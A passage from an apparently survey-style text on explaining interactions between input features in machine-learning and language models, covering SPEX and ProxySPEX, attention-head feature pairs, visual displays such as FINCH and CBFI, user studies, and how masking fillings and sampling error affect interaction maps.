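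SPEX always did better than single-feature scores, but its lead was much smaller for the longest questions than for the shortest. All the results for inputs of more than 1,023 words come from DistilBERT, which is not a chat model. Its standard version reads at most 512 tokens, so the scores for the longest reviews may reflect only their opening parts.

The lists averaged only 82 coefficients for the longest reviews and 36 for the longest DROP paragraphs, so most single words in these inputs can't be listed, and an even smaller share of pairs can be. A pair may be missing because it was too weak for SPEX to detect.

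R² measures how well a list predicts the model's behaviour when a random mask hides about half of the words, but the user wants to understand the model's answer to the complete prompt. A list could have a high R² and still be wrong about that answer.

HotpotQA allows a different check because people have marked the sentences needed to answer each question. In one example, the answer depends on three of 128 sentences, and SPEX's strongest triple was those three, out of 341,376 possible triples. Across the dataset, SPEX also recovered more of the marked sentences than two methods that test all triples. However, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the human labels list sentences without grouping them, whereas SPEX reports combinations. The labels confirm that SPEX found relevant sentences, but not that the model combined them as SPEX reports.

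### From triples to the context of a pair

To find the context of a pair on the recovered list, we can look for larger groups that contain it. Take the earlier example in which the output is 1 if "take", "it" and "easy" are present and "don't" is absent. These are the entries that contain "take" and "it":

| Group | F | Meaning for the pair "take" and "it" |
|---|---|---|
| take, it | +1/16 | The average pair effect is 1/4. |
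| take, it, easy | −1/16 | "Easy" raises the pair effect by 1/2 on average. |
| take, it, don't | +1/16 | "Don't" lowers it by 1/2 on average. |
| take, it, easy, don't | −1/16 | "Don't" lowers it by 1 more when "easy" is present than when it is absent. |

The two triples name the words that matter, including the one that weakens the interaction. The list also gives the pair effect in any context without another run of the model:

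Δv(i,j,S) = 4 · Σ over T ⊆ N∖{i,j} of (−1)^|S∩T| · F(T∪{i,j})

With all four entries, the formula correctly gives 1 when only "easy" is present and 0 in the other three contexts. If the list stopped at triples, the formula would give 3/4 for "easy" alone, −1/4 for "don't" alone, and 1/4 for both or neither. Triples are therefore enough to identify the context words here, but not to describe how they work together.

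This approach suits small contexts. If a pair interacts only when eight other words are all present, the ten words form an AND with 1,024 Fourier coefficients, each of size 1/1,024. These coefficients are probably too small to detect, and many belong to groups of more than five words.

Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. Asked to judge the statement "You should not pull the lever", the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Both uses of "trolley" are therefore part of the context in which "pulling" and "lever" count against the right answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle. That is plausible, and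 one could test it by replacing "trolley" with a less familiar vehicle.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got the same question right in only 11.8% of trials. Many words in the last sentence, which says that pulling the lever may cause strain, had negative scores. Removing that sentence as a direct check raised accuracy to 20.8%. This confirms that the sentence misled the model, but not that particular words in it interact.

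### Fitting decision trees to the masked outputs

Tens of thousands of runs are still too many for most large models. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by training a substitute model that takes little compute to run. They noticed that the large Fourier coefficients are *hierarchical*: if a group of inputs has a large coefficient, the groups formed by removing one of its members usually do too. This was true more than 80% of the time in samples of film reviews and captioned images.

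Decision trees learn such patterns easily. A tree predicts the output by asking a series of questions, such as whether "never" is visible and then whether "fails" is visible. ProxySPEX works in four steps:

1. Mask each feature with a probability of one half, run the language model, and repeat this with new random masks.
2. Fit hundreds or thousands of trees, each of which corrects the remaining error of the trees before it.
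3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients.
4. Keep the largest coefficients, and estimate them again from the original outputs if that improves the predictions. About 200 were enough in the film reviews and captioned images.

The conversion in step 3 is exact and needs no further runs of the language model. It starts at the leaves of a tree and works back to the root. At a question about feature i, let a be the coefficient of a group T in the branch where i is masked, and b its coefficient in the branch where i is visible. The combined coefficients are (a + b)/2 for T and (a − b)/2 for T∪{i}. For the AND of i and j, the branch with i masked is always 0, and the branch with i visible has coefficients of 1/2 for the empty group and −1/2 for {j}. Combining the branches gives 1/4 for the empty group, −1/4 for {i}, −1/4 for {j} and 1/4 for {i,j}.

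The hierarchy comes partly from using Fourier coefficients. The three-way AND has only one nonzero dividend, but it has eight Fourier coefficients of size 1/8, one for each subset of the three features. By Butler and colleagues' measure it is perfectly hierarchical, even though no two features interact without the third. Their finding explains why trees work well, but it doesn't show that language models build large interactions out of smaller ones.

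ProxySPEX was as faithful as SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Because fitting the trees also takes time, the whole procedure was only about three times as fast for DistilBERT and five times as fast for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The tests used texts of 256 to 512 words, sets of 64 to 128 sentences, and image-caption pairs with 60 to 85 features per pair. The question-answering models were versions of Llama 3, but the paper's main text and appendix name different versions.

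The reduction in model runs may not extend to longer prompts. Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n·log₂(n) masks for an input of n words, or about 7,000 to 28,000 for 400 words. For 1,000 words, the same rule gives 20,000 to 80,000 masks, and SPEX's 43,008 runs fall within that range. The researchers based the rule on a rough theoretical argument and did not test longer prompts, which might need fewer masks than the rule gives.

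Trees also do poorly when the interactions are not hierarchical. Butler and colleagues showed this with an artificial function made of ten random groups of five features, with none of the smaller groups inside them. If the trees predict the model badly, their interactions may have little to do with the model. Thies and colleagues have since developed ProxySHAP, which *CUBE* (2025) describes as computing the interactions in the trees exactly and then correcting for the trees' errors.

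### Pairs of features inside the network

SPEX and ProxySPEX treat the language model as a closed box, so they can show that two words interact but not how. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) look at one step inside the model in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, which the AI company Anthropic published in July. They study *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another.

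At each word, the model holds a long list of numbers, x, which represents information about that word and the text before it. An attention head compares the list at the current word q with the list at another word k and computes an *attention score*:

score(q,k) = x_qᵀ · W · x_k

W is a table of weights that the head learnt in training. The higher k's score relative to those of the other words, the more information the head takes from k.

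To interpret the score, Kamath and colleagues train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite each list x as a sum of *learned features*. A learned feature is a pattern in the model's internal numbers that often has a recognisable meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". If feature i has the pattern f_i and is active with strength a_i, then

x = Σ over i of a_i · f_i + b + e

where b is a constant and e is the part that the features fail to capture. Putting this into the formula for the score gives

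score(q,k) = Σ over i, Σ over j of a_i(q) · a_j(k) · (f_iᵀ · W · f_j) + terms with b or e

Each term in the double sum is the pair effect, on the score, of one learned feature at the attending word and one at the attended word. The formula is linear in each of the two lists, so this effect is the same whatever other features are active, and there is no context to display for it. Some models rescale x before this step, and for them the sum holds only approximately.

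The context matters both before and after this step. Before it, the surrounding text determines which learned features are active. Kamath and colleagues show this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, and the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads that attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The information that Sally is an aunt isn't in the word "Sally" itself. Other heads have already brought it there from the first "Aunt", through a feature pair that matches a first name with a title before a name.

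To test this explanation, they reduced the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads used them to compute attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts. Because the experiment changed the features directly, this is good evidence that they guide attention in this prompt. It doesn't establish that these heads have the same role in other texts.

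A pair of learned features can also lower a score. When the model answers whether a banana is yellow, the pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the scores of one set of heads and lowers those of another, while "red" and "banana" do the reverse. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

Context matters again once the scores are computed, because words compete for attention. Suppose a pair of features raises one word's score from 0 to 2. If the only other word scores 0, the first word's share of attention rises from 50% to 88%. If the other word scores 4, the first word's share rises only from 2% to 12%. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains the scores but not this competition. The method does list the pairs that lower a score, but someone has to search them for the important ones.

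They also note that many pairs contribute to a typical score, so a short explanation leaves much out. The uncaptured part e can hide a step, and in a multiple-choice question it kept them from fully tracing how the model recognised the correct answer. They left the effect of word position for future work. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* shows how to include a common way of encoding position in the same kind of formula.

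Other researchers continued this work in 2026. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits attention scores into a few interpretable components. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) ranks pairs of learned features by their average interaction over 10,000 tokens. The average includes only tokens where the pair's interaction is nonzero, so a pair that interacts strongly but very rarely can rank near the top.

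### Texts as a display of context

Kamath and colleagues list the terms of a score from largest to smallest, with the two learned features of each pair side by side. Readers can hover over a feature to see its description and texts in which it is active. These texts show the context in which the model uses the feature. For "name of an aunt or uncle", for example, we would expect the texts to show names that follow "Aunt" or "Uncle".

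A later article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows the same kind of display for a whole attention head. The head helps with rhymes, and in one poem it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Colours show how strongly each word attends to others, and readers can point at a word to see which words it attends to.

A context map compares versions of one input, while the example texts for a feature come from many inputs and show what tends to surround it. They don't show which words made the feature active in a particular prompt. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the researchers had to trace the feature back through earlier heads to find that the information came from the first "Aunt".

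## How can a pair and its context be drawn, and do people understand the drawings?

A pair of inputs has a separate interaction value for every context, and a page has room for only a few of these values. Many displays leave out the context. Those that include it usually add one feature at a time or describe the context's effect in a single word.

### Matrices and networks of pairs

The most compact display is a matrix with a row and a column for each feature, where each cell's colour shows one pair's interaction. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, drew one for a model that predicts medical insurance charges. Smoking and body mass index (BMI) had by far the strongest interaction, at $3,464 on average over 30 people, followed by age and number of children at $899. Oh measured each pair with all other features at their real values and ignored the effects' signs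 when averaging.

A network plot shows pair scores as lines between points. *Beyond feature attribution* (Oh, 2026) includes one for the same insurance data, with thicker lines for stronger interactions and orange lines for negative ones. Age and smoking are the hubs, and the line between them is one of the strongest. A different pair therefore stands out in the network than in the matrix, although both describe random forests trained on the same data. One reason may be that the network's method uses changes in the model's error for this kind of task, while the matrix's method uses changes in the prediction. The signs in the network are also doubtful, because its formula for a pair is exactly minus the pair effect. An AND therefore gets −1, which counts as suppressive under the paper's own rules.

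Neither picture shows context, although a network drawing can appear to. In the three-way AND, each pair has an effect of 1 when all three features are present, so the drawing is a triangle. A function that adds 1 for every complete pair among i, j and k gives the same triangle, but its pair effects don't depend on a third feature, as those of the AND do.

### Bars and graphs for larger groups

The software library shapiq computes Shapley interactions of any order and can draw interactions among more than two features. Its graphs show features as points and an interaction of three features as a shape that joins all three. Its force plots line up bars for single features and for groups. Each bar shows how much a feature or group raises or lowers the prediction, and together the bars take it from its average to its final value.

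The user must choose how large a group to include, and this choice can change the picture completely. k-SII, one of the indices in shapiq, divides the whole output among groups up to the chosen size. For the three-way AND with a limit of three, k-SII gives 1 to the triple and 0 to everything else. With a limit of two, each pair gets +1/2 and each single feature gets −1/6. These scores also add up to 1, but a reader would see three features that each lower the output, even though none of them has any effect alone.

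### Heat maps over two features

A matrix shows one number for each pair of features, while a two-feature heat map shows only one pair, with the values of feature i on one axis, the values of feature j on the other, and the output as colour.

For some models this heat map is complete. A neural additive model trains a small network for each feature and adds up their outputs, and extended versions also have a term for each of a chosen set of pairs:

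f(x) = c + Σ over i of f_i(x_i) + Σ over chosen pairs (i,j) of f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Because f_ij depends only on features i and j, the pair effect is the same in every context, and a heat map of f_ij shows all of it. This restriction also means the model can't learn a three-way AND.

For other models, researchers often plot *partial dependence*. They set features i and j to chosen values in every row of the data, keep the other features as they are, and average the predictions. This average can hide context completely. In the majority vote, if k is present in half of the rows, the average is 0 with neither i nor j, 1/2 with one of them and 1 with both, so the heat map looks like a plain sum. A heat map for the rows with k would show an OR, and one for the rows without k would show an AND.

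### Adding the context one feature at a time

*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) splits the data in this way repeatedly. It is an interactive tool for tabular data that explains one prediction at a time. In the main example, a network predicts hourly bike rentals, and FINCH explains its prediction for 3 a.m. on a winter weekend.

1. The user puts the hour on the horizontal axis. FINCH averages the predictions for each hour over all 13,903 rows of the data and draws a grey curve, which peaks at the rush hours. A green line marks 3 a.m.
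2. The user adds "weekend". FINCH computes the curve again from weekend rows only and draws it in purple. The rush-hour peaks disappear and an afternoon peak takes their place. Colour fills the gap between the two curves.
3. The user adds "winter". A new purple curve uses only winter weekends, the previous curve fades, and colour now fills the gap between those two. The grey curve stays for comparison.

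FINCH suggests the next feature by showing small versions of all the possible plots, ranked by the strength of the interaction at the current hour.

FINCH uses only real rows, so unlike partial dependence, it never runs the model on combinations that don't occur in the data, such as July in winter. It can also plot the true outcomes next to the predictions. On Titanic passenger data, this showed that the model underestimated the survival of 30-year-old women.

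But using real rows makes it harder to tell what the model does. For example, a model might predict rentals from temperature alone. Temperature rises more steeply from night to afternoon in summer than in winter, so FINCH's curve over the hours would also be steeper in summer. The display would then show an interaction between hour and season, even though the model uses neither.

### How many rows support a curve?

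Fewer rows match with each added feature, so FINCH selects rows by their similarity to the current row on the added features. It includes the most similar 5% of all rows, with a minimum of 50, and every row that is almost identical.

In the bike data, 5% is about 695 rows. If two sevenths of the rows are from weekends and a quarter of those are from winter, about 990 rows match both conditions. If the user then adds a feature with four equally common values, only about 250 rows match all three conditions. FINCH still takes 695, so nearly two thirds of them fall outside the context in the label.

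FINCH gives the number of rows and shows how they are distributed. A strip below the plot is bright at hours with many rows, and further strips do the same for the added features. Brightness is relative, so a small set of rows looks as bright as a large one, and the reader also has to check the count. FINCH also smooths curves over features with more than 24 values, and smooths more when there are fewer rows, so a very smooth curve can be a sign of weak evidence.

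### The comparison that is missing from the curves

The sequence of curves leaves out one of the four averages needed to measure an interaction. In data on diabetes, Kleinau and colleagues showed the average risk for men and women, then for those who exercise, and then for those who exercise and have high blood pressure. They concluded that high blood pressure neutralises the protective effect of exercise. To know whether exercise still protects people with high blood pressure, we also need the average risk for everyone with high blood pressure, whether or not they exercise.

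An optional view supplies this number. It splits the change from adding a feature Z into a main effect, which is the same along the whole curve, and an interaction:

change at each point = [average for Z alone − overall average] + interaction

This can be confusing to read. Suppose the average prediction is 190 bikes overall and 110 in winter, so the main effect of winter is −80. At 3 a.m., the weekend curve is at 30 bikes and the winter weekend curve is at 15. The main effect alone would lower the prediction from 30 to −50. Because the winter weekend curve is 65 above that, the view shows an interaction of +65, even though the prediction is halved in winter.

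### Naming what the context does

The matrix of insurance data comes from localised CBFI, where CBFI stands for case-based feature importance. Its main output is a label for each feature that describes what the context does to it. To find the label, Oh runs the model on four hybrid versions of the input, mixing the row to be explained with another row from the data:

- the complete row
- the row with feature i from the other row
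- the other row with feature i from the row to be explained
- the complete other row

The first output minus the second is the effect of feature i *in context*. The third minus the fourth is its *standalone* effect. The second minus the fourth is the effect of the remaining features without i. Oh averages each effect over 100 or 200 other rows. The in-context effect minus the standalone effect is the pair effect between feature i and all the other features treated as one unit.

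| Label | What happens to the feature's effect |
|---|---|
| Inactive | It is negligible both alone and in context. |
| Standalone | It is about the same in both. |
| Amplified | It is stronger in context. |
| Reversed | It has the opposite direction in context. |
| Redundant | It is weaker in context, and the other features make up at least half of the loss. |
| Gated | It is weaker in context, and the other features do not replace it. |

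The last two labels distinguish cases that a pair score cannot. Suppose two features take random values between 0 and 1, and a value above 0.5 counts as high. An OR model outputs 1 if either feature is high, and an AND model outputs 1 only if both are. The table shows the score calculation for an OR with both features high and for an AND with only the first feature high.

| | OR, both high | AND, only x₁ high |
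|---|---|---|
| Both features real | 1 | 0 |
| Only x₁ real | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only x₂ real | 1 | 0 |
| Neither real | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Pair effect | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25 | 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25 |
| x₁ standalone | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| x₁ in context | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ without x₁ | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Label for x₁ | Redundant | Gated |

A matrix would give the OR pair and the AND pair the same colour. When x₂ is present, x₁ adds nothing in either pair, because x₂ is already enough in the OR and blocks x₁ in the AND. Only the effect of x₂ without x₁ distinguishes them.

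Oh tested this on models trained on functions with known rules. Pair scores combined with the feature's own score never distinguished redundant from gated features. CBFI identified 74% of the redundant cases and 76% of the gated ones, but a standard Shapley index did about as well once Oh added the combined score of all the other features. The improvement therefore comes from the labels and this added score, both of which other methods can adopt. The labels also depend on the threshold for counting an effect. With the default threshold, 95% of the labels matched those for the true function, but with a threshold a tenth as large, only 60% to 70% did.

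On the insurance data, smoking has a standalone effect of about $18,800 for smokers. The context adds about $7,200 for smokers with a BMI of 30 or more, for a total of roughly $26,000, and subtracts about $8,800 for other smokers, for a total of roughly $10,000. Oh plotted the context's contribution against BMI, which makes the change at 30 visible. *Beyond feature attribution* reports almost no main effect of smoking for the same data. Oh has since traced a near-zero result in an earlier version of the work to a rule that credited a feature only if it alone matched the full model's accuracy.

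A label does not identify which other feature is responsible. To find it, Oh computes the pair scores with all other features at their real values. This can fail when two conditions are unmet at once. For example, a three-way AND might have features i, j and k, each present in half of the data. In a row with i but without j and k, feature i is gated, since its effect is 1/8 alone and 0 in context. But restoring only j or only k changes nothing, because the other is still absent. Feature i therefore has a pair score of 0 with each, and the search finds neither gate.

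### Do people like the displays?

Oh did not test the labels on people. Kleinau and colleagues tested FINCH with five machine-learning experts, one of whom had helped define what the tool should do. After a guided tutorial on the bike data, the experts used FINCH by themselves to answer questions about the diabetes data while thinking aloud, then filled in questionnaires. The study did not compare FINCH with another display, and the paper does not report how many answers were right.

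The experts gave FINCH 82 out of 100 on a standard usability scale and agreed that it helped them understand the model. They quickly understood what happens when the user adds one feature, but some needed help when more were added. All five struggled with the view that separates main effects from interactions, though three eventually felt they understood it. This view was the hardest part of FINCH to read, but it also comes closest to measuring an interaction because it contains the average that the ordinary curves leave out.

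A few experts found the tool pleasant and useful, but these results can't show that the experts understood the model better. Kleinau and colleagues cite earlier research in which even meaningless explanations increased people's trust in a prediction.

### Do the displays agree with people?

A second kind of evidence comes from comparing a display with what people have marked as important. Tsang and colleagues did this with existing labels and recruited no participants. Besides the ratings of phrases in film reviews, they used photographs in which people had outlined and named the objects. A good score should rank parts of the image that belong to the predicted category above parts that don't. For the highest and lowest 10% of scores, ArchAttribute did so with probability 0.92, compared with 0.79 for Integrated Gradients and 0.53 for the Shapley interaction index, where 0.5 is chance.

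The interaction indices also matched people's ratings of phrases poorly. Their correlations were −0.02 for the Shapley interaction index, 0.13 for Integrated Hessians and 0.29 for the Shapley Taylor index, compared with 0.84 for ArchAttribute. But the raters judged whether a phrase was positive or negative, which is its joint effect, not whether its words interact. An index that correctly gives "bad" and "awful" a positive pair effect will therefore differ from their ratings.

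*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) comes closer to interactions, because its human labels include pairs. It compares explanations made of single words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases. The language models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, or whether evidence supports a claim. With BERT on the first task, the best phrase-pair explanations reached 78% agreement with people on which words matter, but only 57% on which parts belong together.

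*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explanations using pairs agreed with people more than those using single words, which often scored below a random baseline. However, pairs of phrases did worse on comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's output changes when the highlighted words are removed. The explanations that looked most sensible to people therefore left out more of what the model relied on, which is a reason not to choose a display by agreement alone. If an image classifier recognises ducks by the water around them, a faithful display has to highlight the water, even though this lowers its agreement with people.

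### Do people predict the model better?

The most useful test of a display is whether it helps people answer questions about the model that they would otherwise get wrong. Lerman and colleagues ran a similar test with ten people, using Taylor-CAM on the questions about six coloured shapes. For each of 15 images, participants saw the four strongest interactions and guessed which shape the question was about and which of three questions it was. The table shows how often they guessed the question correctly.

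| Question | Grad-CAM | GLIDER | Taylor-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest shape | 44% | 39% | 76% |
| Furthest shape | 14% | 39% | 55% |
| Number with the same shape | 30% | 24% | 48% |

Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, so Taylor-CAM helped with all three questions. The shape was harder to identify. With Taylor-CAM, accuracy ranged from 10% for purple to 47% for pink and averaged 31% over the six colours, compared with 17% by chance.

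The study is small, and at least some of the images differed between methods, since the Grad-CAM sample contained no question about a purple shape. Participants also guessed the question the network was given rather than its answer. A network might answer correctly by using a shortcut, and a display that revealed the shortcut would make the question harder to guess.

Lerman and colleagues found what may be such a shortcut in a simpler network, which had to output "stop" when an image contained both a car and a red yield sign. In some images, Taylor-CAM linked one car to the other cars and left out the sign. They inferred that the network checks whether there is a car but no red car. This would work because every object had a different colour, so if no car was red, the red object had to be the sign. If they are right, the network should wrongly output "stop" for an image with cars and no red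 object, which they could have tested.

A larger study measured more directly what people can work out about a model. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces models called CALMs, which have several curves for a feature, each valid under stated conditions on other features. For example, the effect of the hour on bike rentals could have one curve for working days and another for weekends. Twenty-five people used both these curves and the two-feature heat maps of an additive model with pair terms to estimate how much a feature contributed to a prediction and how the prediction would change if a feature changed.

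On real data, participants answered 54% of the questions correctly with the curves and 34% with the heat maps. Participants who considered themselves more expert did no better with the heat maps than the others. The result favours displays that state the context in words and then show one curve for it, as FINCH also does. But the two displays belonged to different models, which may have learnt functions of different difficulty. Numbers are also easier to read from a curve than from a colour, so part of the difference may be unrelated to context. Even with the curves, participants got nearly half of the questions wrong, despite having received instructions on how to read them.

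In both studies, people could see the display when they answered. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses a stricter design for heat maps of single features. Participants learn to predict how a simulated AI classifies curves over time, with a heat map that marks the part of each curve the AI relies on. They then have to classify new curves without the heat map. The accuracy of the heat maps also varies between groups, from full overlap with the correct part down to 55%.

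The same design would work for displays of context. One group could learn from single scores, another from pair scores, a third from context maps, and a fourth from context maps with the wrong features highlighted. Each person would then see new inputs without any display and predict whether hiding a feature makes a pair's interaction stronger or weaker. If the third group did no better than the fourth, people would not be learning anything about context from the maps, even if they liked them.

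## How reliable are the displays?

A reader who understands a context map can still draw a false conclusion from it, because the numbers behind the map may be wrong. These numbers depend on what fills the masked patches, which contexts are in the sample and how the method averages over them. Researchers have examined these sources of error for single scores and for averages over many pairs, but hardly at all for maps.

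### What fills the gaps

In a typical context on an unweighted map, about half of the patches are missing, scattered at random over the image. No photograph in the training data looks like this, so the network's response to such an image may be a poor guide to how it handles real ones.

The filling alone can also change the sign of a pair effect. Suppose a network outputs the brightness of patch i multiplied by that of patch j, where black is 0 and white is 1. Patch i has brightness 0.4 and patch j has brightness 0.8. If their fillings have brightness b_i and b_j, the pair effect is (0.4 − b_i)(0.8 − b_j).

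| Filling | b_i | b_j | Pair effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (black) | 0 | 0 | +0.32 |
| Average over the data | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.03 |
| Blurred version of the image | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.04 |
| Patches from a generative model | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.01 |

All of these are calculated correctly, but each compares the real patches with a different filling. Both patches are brighter than black fillings. When the average is used instead, one patch is darker than its filling and the other is brighter, so the product is negative.

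The filling also limits which features can appear as context. If a patch is identical to its filling, masking it changes nothing, so it stays at the neutral level of the map. A black patch can therefore never stand out when masked patches are filled with zeros, however much the network relies on it. The same is true of a patch of average grey when the filling is an average.

A filling that only partly removes a feature makes context look less important than it is. For x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1,1,1), the interaction between the first two features with a filling of 0 is 0 without x₃ and 1 with it. With a filling of 0.5, it is 0.125 without x₃ and 0.25 with it. The third feature then seems only to double the interaction, when in fact the first two features don't interact without it.

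Generated fillings look more natural, but they can hide interactions that the network depends on. Oh notes that replacing features independently of the rest can create unrealistic combinations, while replacements that fit the rest change what the explanation measures. In an image, a good generator can restore a missing patch almost perfectly when everything around it is visible. Masking the patch then hardly changes the output, so interactions in large contexts look weak.

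### Learning what to fill in

*Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes judging a filling by whether it removes every interaction that involves the masked feature and creates no new ones. Its example is the function w·(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3) at x_p = 3 and x_q = 4. Filling x_p with 2 and x_q with 3 gives only one nonzero Harsanyi dividend, w for the pair. Filling both with 1 gives four: 2w for the empty set, −4w for x_p, −3w for x_q, and 6w for the pair.

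To compare fillings, they masked random patches in 20 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 20 from CIFAR-10. For each masked image, they added up the absolute dividends, subtracted the total for white noise and divided the result by the total for the original image. A lower ratio is better.

| Filling | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.80 |
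| Blurred | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Generated to fit the visible part | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The average was the best conventional filling on MNIST and the worst on CIFAR-10, so a choice that works for one kind of image may not work for another. Surprisingly, MNIST images masked with zeros contained more interaction than the originals. The digits are normally white on black, so a black patch should look like empty background, but perhaps cutting through the strokes created new shapes.

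If m of the features in a group have wrong fillings, the group's single dividend can provably split into as many as 2ᵐ dividends, most of them for smaller groups. Ren and colleagues therefore learn the fillings by adjusting them step by step to reduce the contributions that features make in small contexts, which contain up to a fifth of the patches in an image or up to half of the features in a table.

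Learned fillings were tested on 100 random functions with inputs of 0 or 1. A filling counted as correct if it ended up closer to the right value than to the wrong one. Between 98.1% and 98.7% were correct, depending on the starting values and the version of the method. On a second set of functions, 87% to 92% were correct. Learned fillings also gave correct Shapley values for all features in a set of sums and products, while filling with zeros gave correct values for 83% of features and filling with averages for 73%.

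These results depend on treating the simplest description of a function as the true one. One of the test functions contains the term −1.98·x₆·(x₄ − 0.94), in an example where both features are 1. If x₄ is filled with 0.94 and x₆ with 0, the supposedly correct values, the pair effect is −0.12. If both are filled with 0, x₆ adds 1.86 by itself and the pair effect is −1.98. Both descriptions give the same total of −0.12, and nothing in the function makes either one wrong.

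The criterion also has a trivial solution if the method learns a separate filling for each image, as Ren and colleagues allow. If the filling equals the image, masking changes nothing and every interaction disappears. Sharing one filling across many images prevents this. But even shared fillings weaken interactions in small contexts by design, so they are unsuitable for measuring how strong those interactions are.

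### How sampling error grows from a number to a map

Suppose we sample K contexts, including each patch with probability 1/2. Let σ be the standard deviation of a pair's effect across contexts. The average pair effect then has a standard error of σ/√K. The contrast of a patch has a standard error of 2σ/√K, because it compares the half of the contexts that contain the patch with the half that don't. For 100 contexts, these errors are 0.1σ and 0.2σ.

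A map also has 254 contrasts, so even if no patch mattered, about 13 would pass the usual 5% test by chance, and the largest would be about three standard errors (0.6σ) from zero. To keep the risk of any false alarm on the map at 5%, a patch should count only if its contrast is at least 3.7 standard errors from zero.

A real influence is harder to see when more patches share it. If a single patch switches the interaction on and off, its contrast is 2σ, which is easy to see. If q patches each add the same amount to the pair effect, each has a contrast of 2σ/√q. With ten patches this is 0.63σ, about the same as the largest contrast that arises by chance, and with 50 it is only 0.28σ. It takes about 9q contexts just to make the real contrasts as large as the largest chance contrast.

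Repeated runs would measure the displays' reliability directly. If two people each draw K contexts and make a contrast map of the same pair, the correlation between their maps will be at most about K/(K + 254). That is 0.28 for 100 contexts, 0.80 for 1,000 and 0.90 for 2,300. Maps with a low correlation can still be useful, since a single dominant patch would stand out on both, but most of the remaining pattern would be noise.

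Published stability tests cover single numbers. They measure instability by repeating a calculation with new samples and dividing the average difference between runs by the average size of the result. Zhang and colleagues' dropout paper found that the instability of an image's average interaction strength fell below 0.1 with more than 500 samples. Deng and colleagues found that the instability of J^(m) was below 0.05 with more than 100 contexts per size. Both quantities average over many pairs, which removes much of the noise that a map of one pair would show.

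Both quantities can be stable but wrong. They use absolute values, so noise pushes them upwards by a similar amount in every run. If 100 pairs had no interaction, the average absolute value of their estimates would have an instability of only about 0.09, which would count as stable. But that instability would not fall as the sample grew. In both studies instability did fall, so the measured strengths were not pure noise.

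Precision may also vary with context size. Medium-sized contexts differ from each other more than very small or very large ones, so the same 100 samples may give a less precise average for medium sizes, where J^(m) is low. The instability figure that Deng and colleagues published is an average over all sizes, so it can't show whether this happens.

### What the original paper tested

In the paper that introduced context maps, Zhang and colleagues carefully tested their method for dividing a run of neighbouring features into groups that work together, but not the maps themselves. They built three sets of 10,000 functions with known groups, such as x₁ + x₂·x₃ + x₄·x₅ + x₆ + x₇, and measured how often each method grouped the features of an operation correctly.

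| Method | Sums and products | AND and OR | Sums and powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Based on feature importance | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.846 |
| Based on pair interactions | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The new method was almost perfect, but so was an older one that simply joined pairs with positive interactions. The first column is also an easy test, because either two groups of two or one group of four counted as correct for features 2 to 5 in the example. A method that put everything in one group would therefore also score 1.000.

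For language models, the paper compares exact values with its measure of how strongly a group of words interacts. The exact values could be calculated only for sentences of fewer than 12 words. The error became small after 100 rounds of optimisation. With more than 1,000 samples, the instability was below 0.1 for all five networks on both datasets. None of these tests involves the maps, and the paper cites its supplement only for proofs.

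The functions with AND and OR would have made a good test. One of them is x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₄ AND x₅) OR x₆ OR x₇. Features 2 and 3 interact only when nothing else makes the output 1, which happens in three of the 32 contexts: the empty one, {4} and {5}. The original formula therefore gives 1 to features 4 and 5, and 0 to features 1, 6 and 7.

Features 4 and 5 are the hottest on that map, although no feature ever strengthens this interaction. Together they switch it off. A contrast map correctly gives all five features negative values, −1/16 for features 4 and 5 and −3/16 for the others.

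Later work did not fill this gap. In a supplement, Ren and colleagues compared zeros with average values, but only for interactions averaged over pairs and images, not for their maps.

### Why three indices give three answers

Even exactly computed values can differ, because there are several ways to average a pair's effect over contexts. Four conditions, including efficiency, single out the Shapley value for individual inputs. Many indices satisfy these conditions when researchers extend them to pairs, so each proposal adds or changes a condition.

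- The Shapley interaction index gives up efficiency. It requires instead that the score of a pair equals the change in one feature's score when the other goes from always absent to always present.
- Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, keep efficiency. If the user asks for single features and pairs, a larger interaction contributes only to the pairs.
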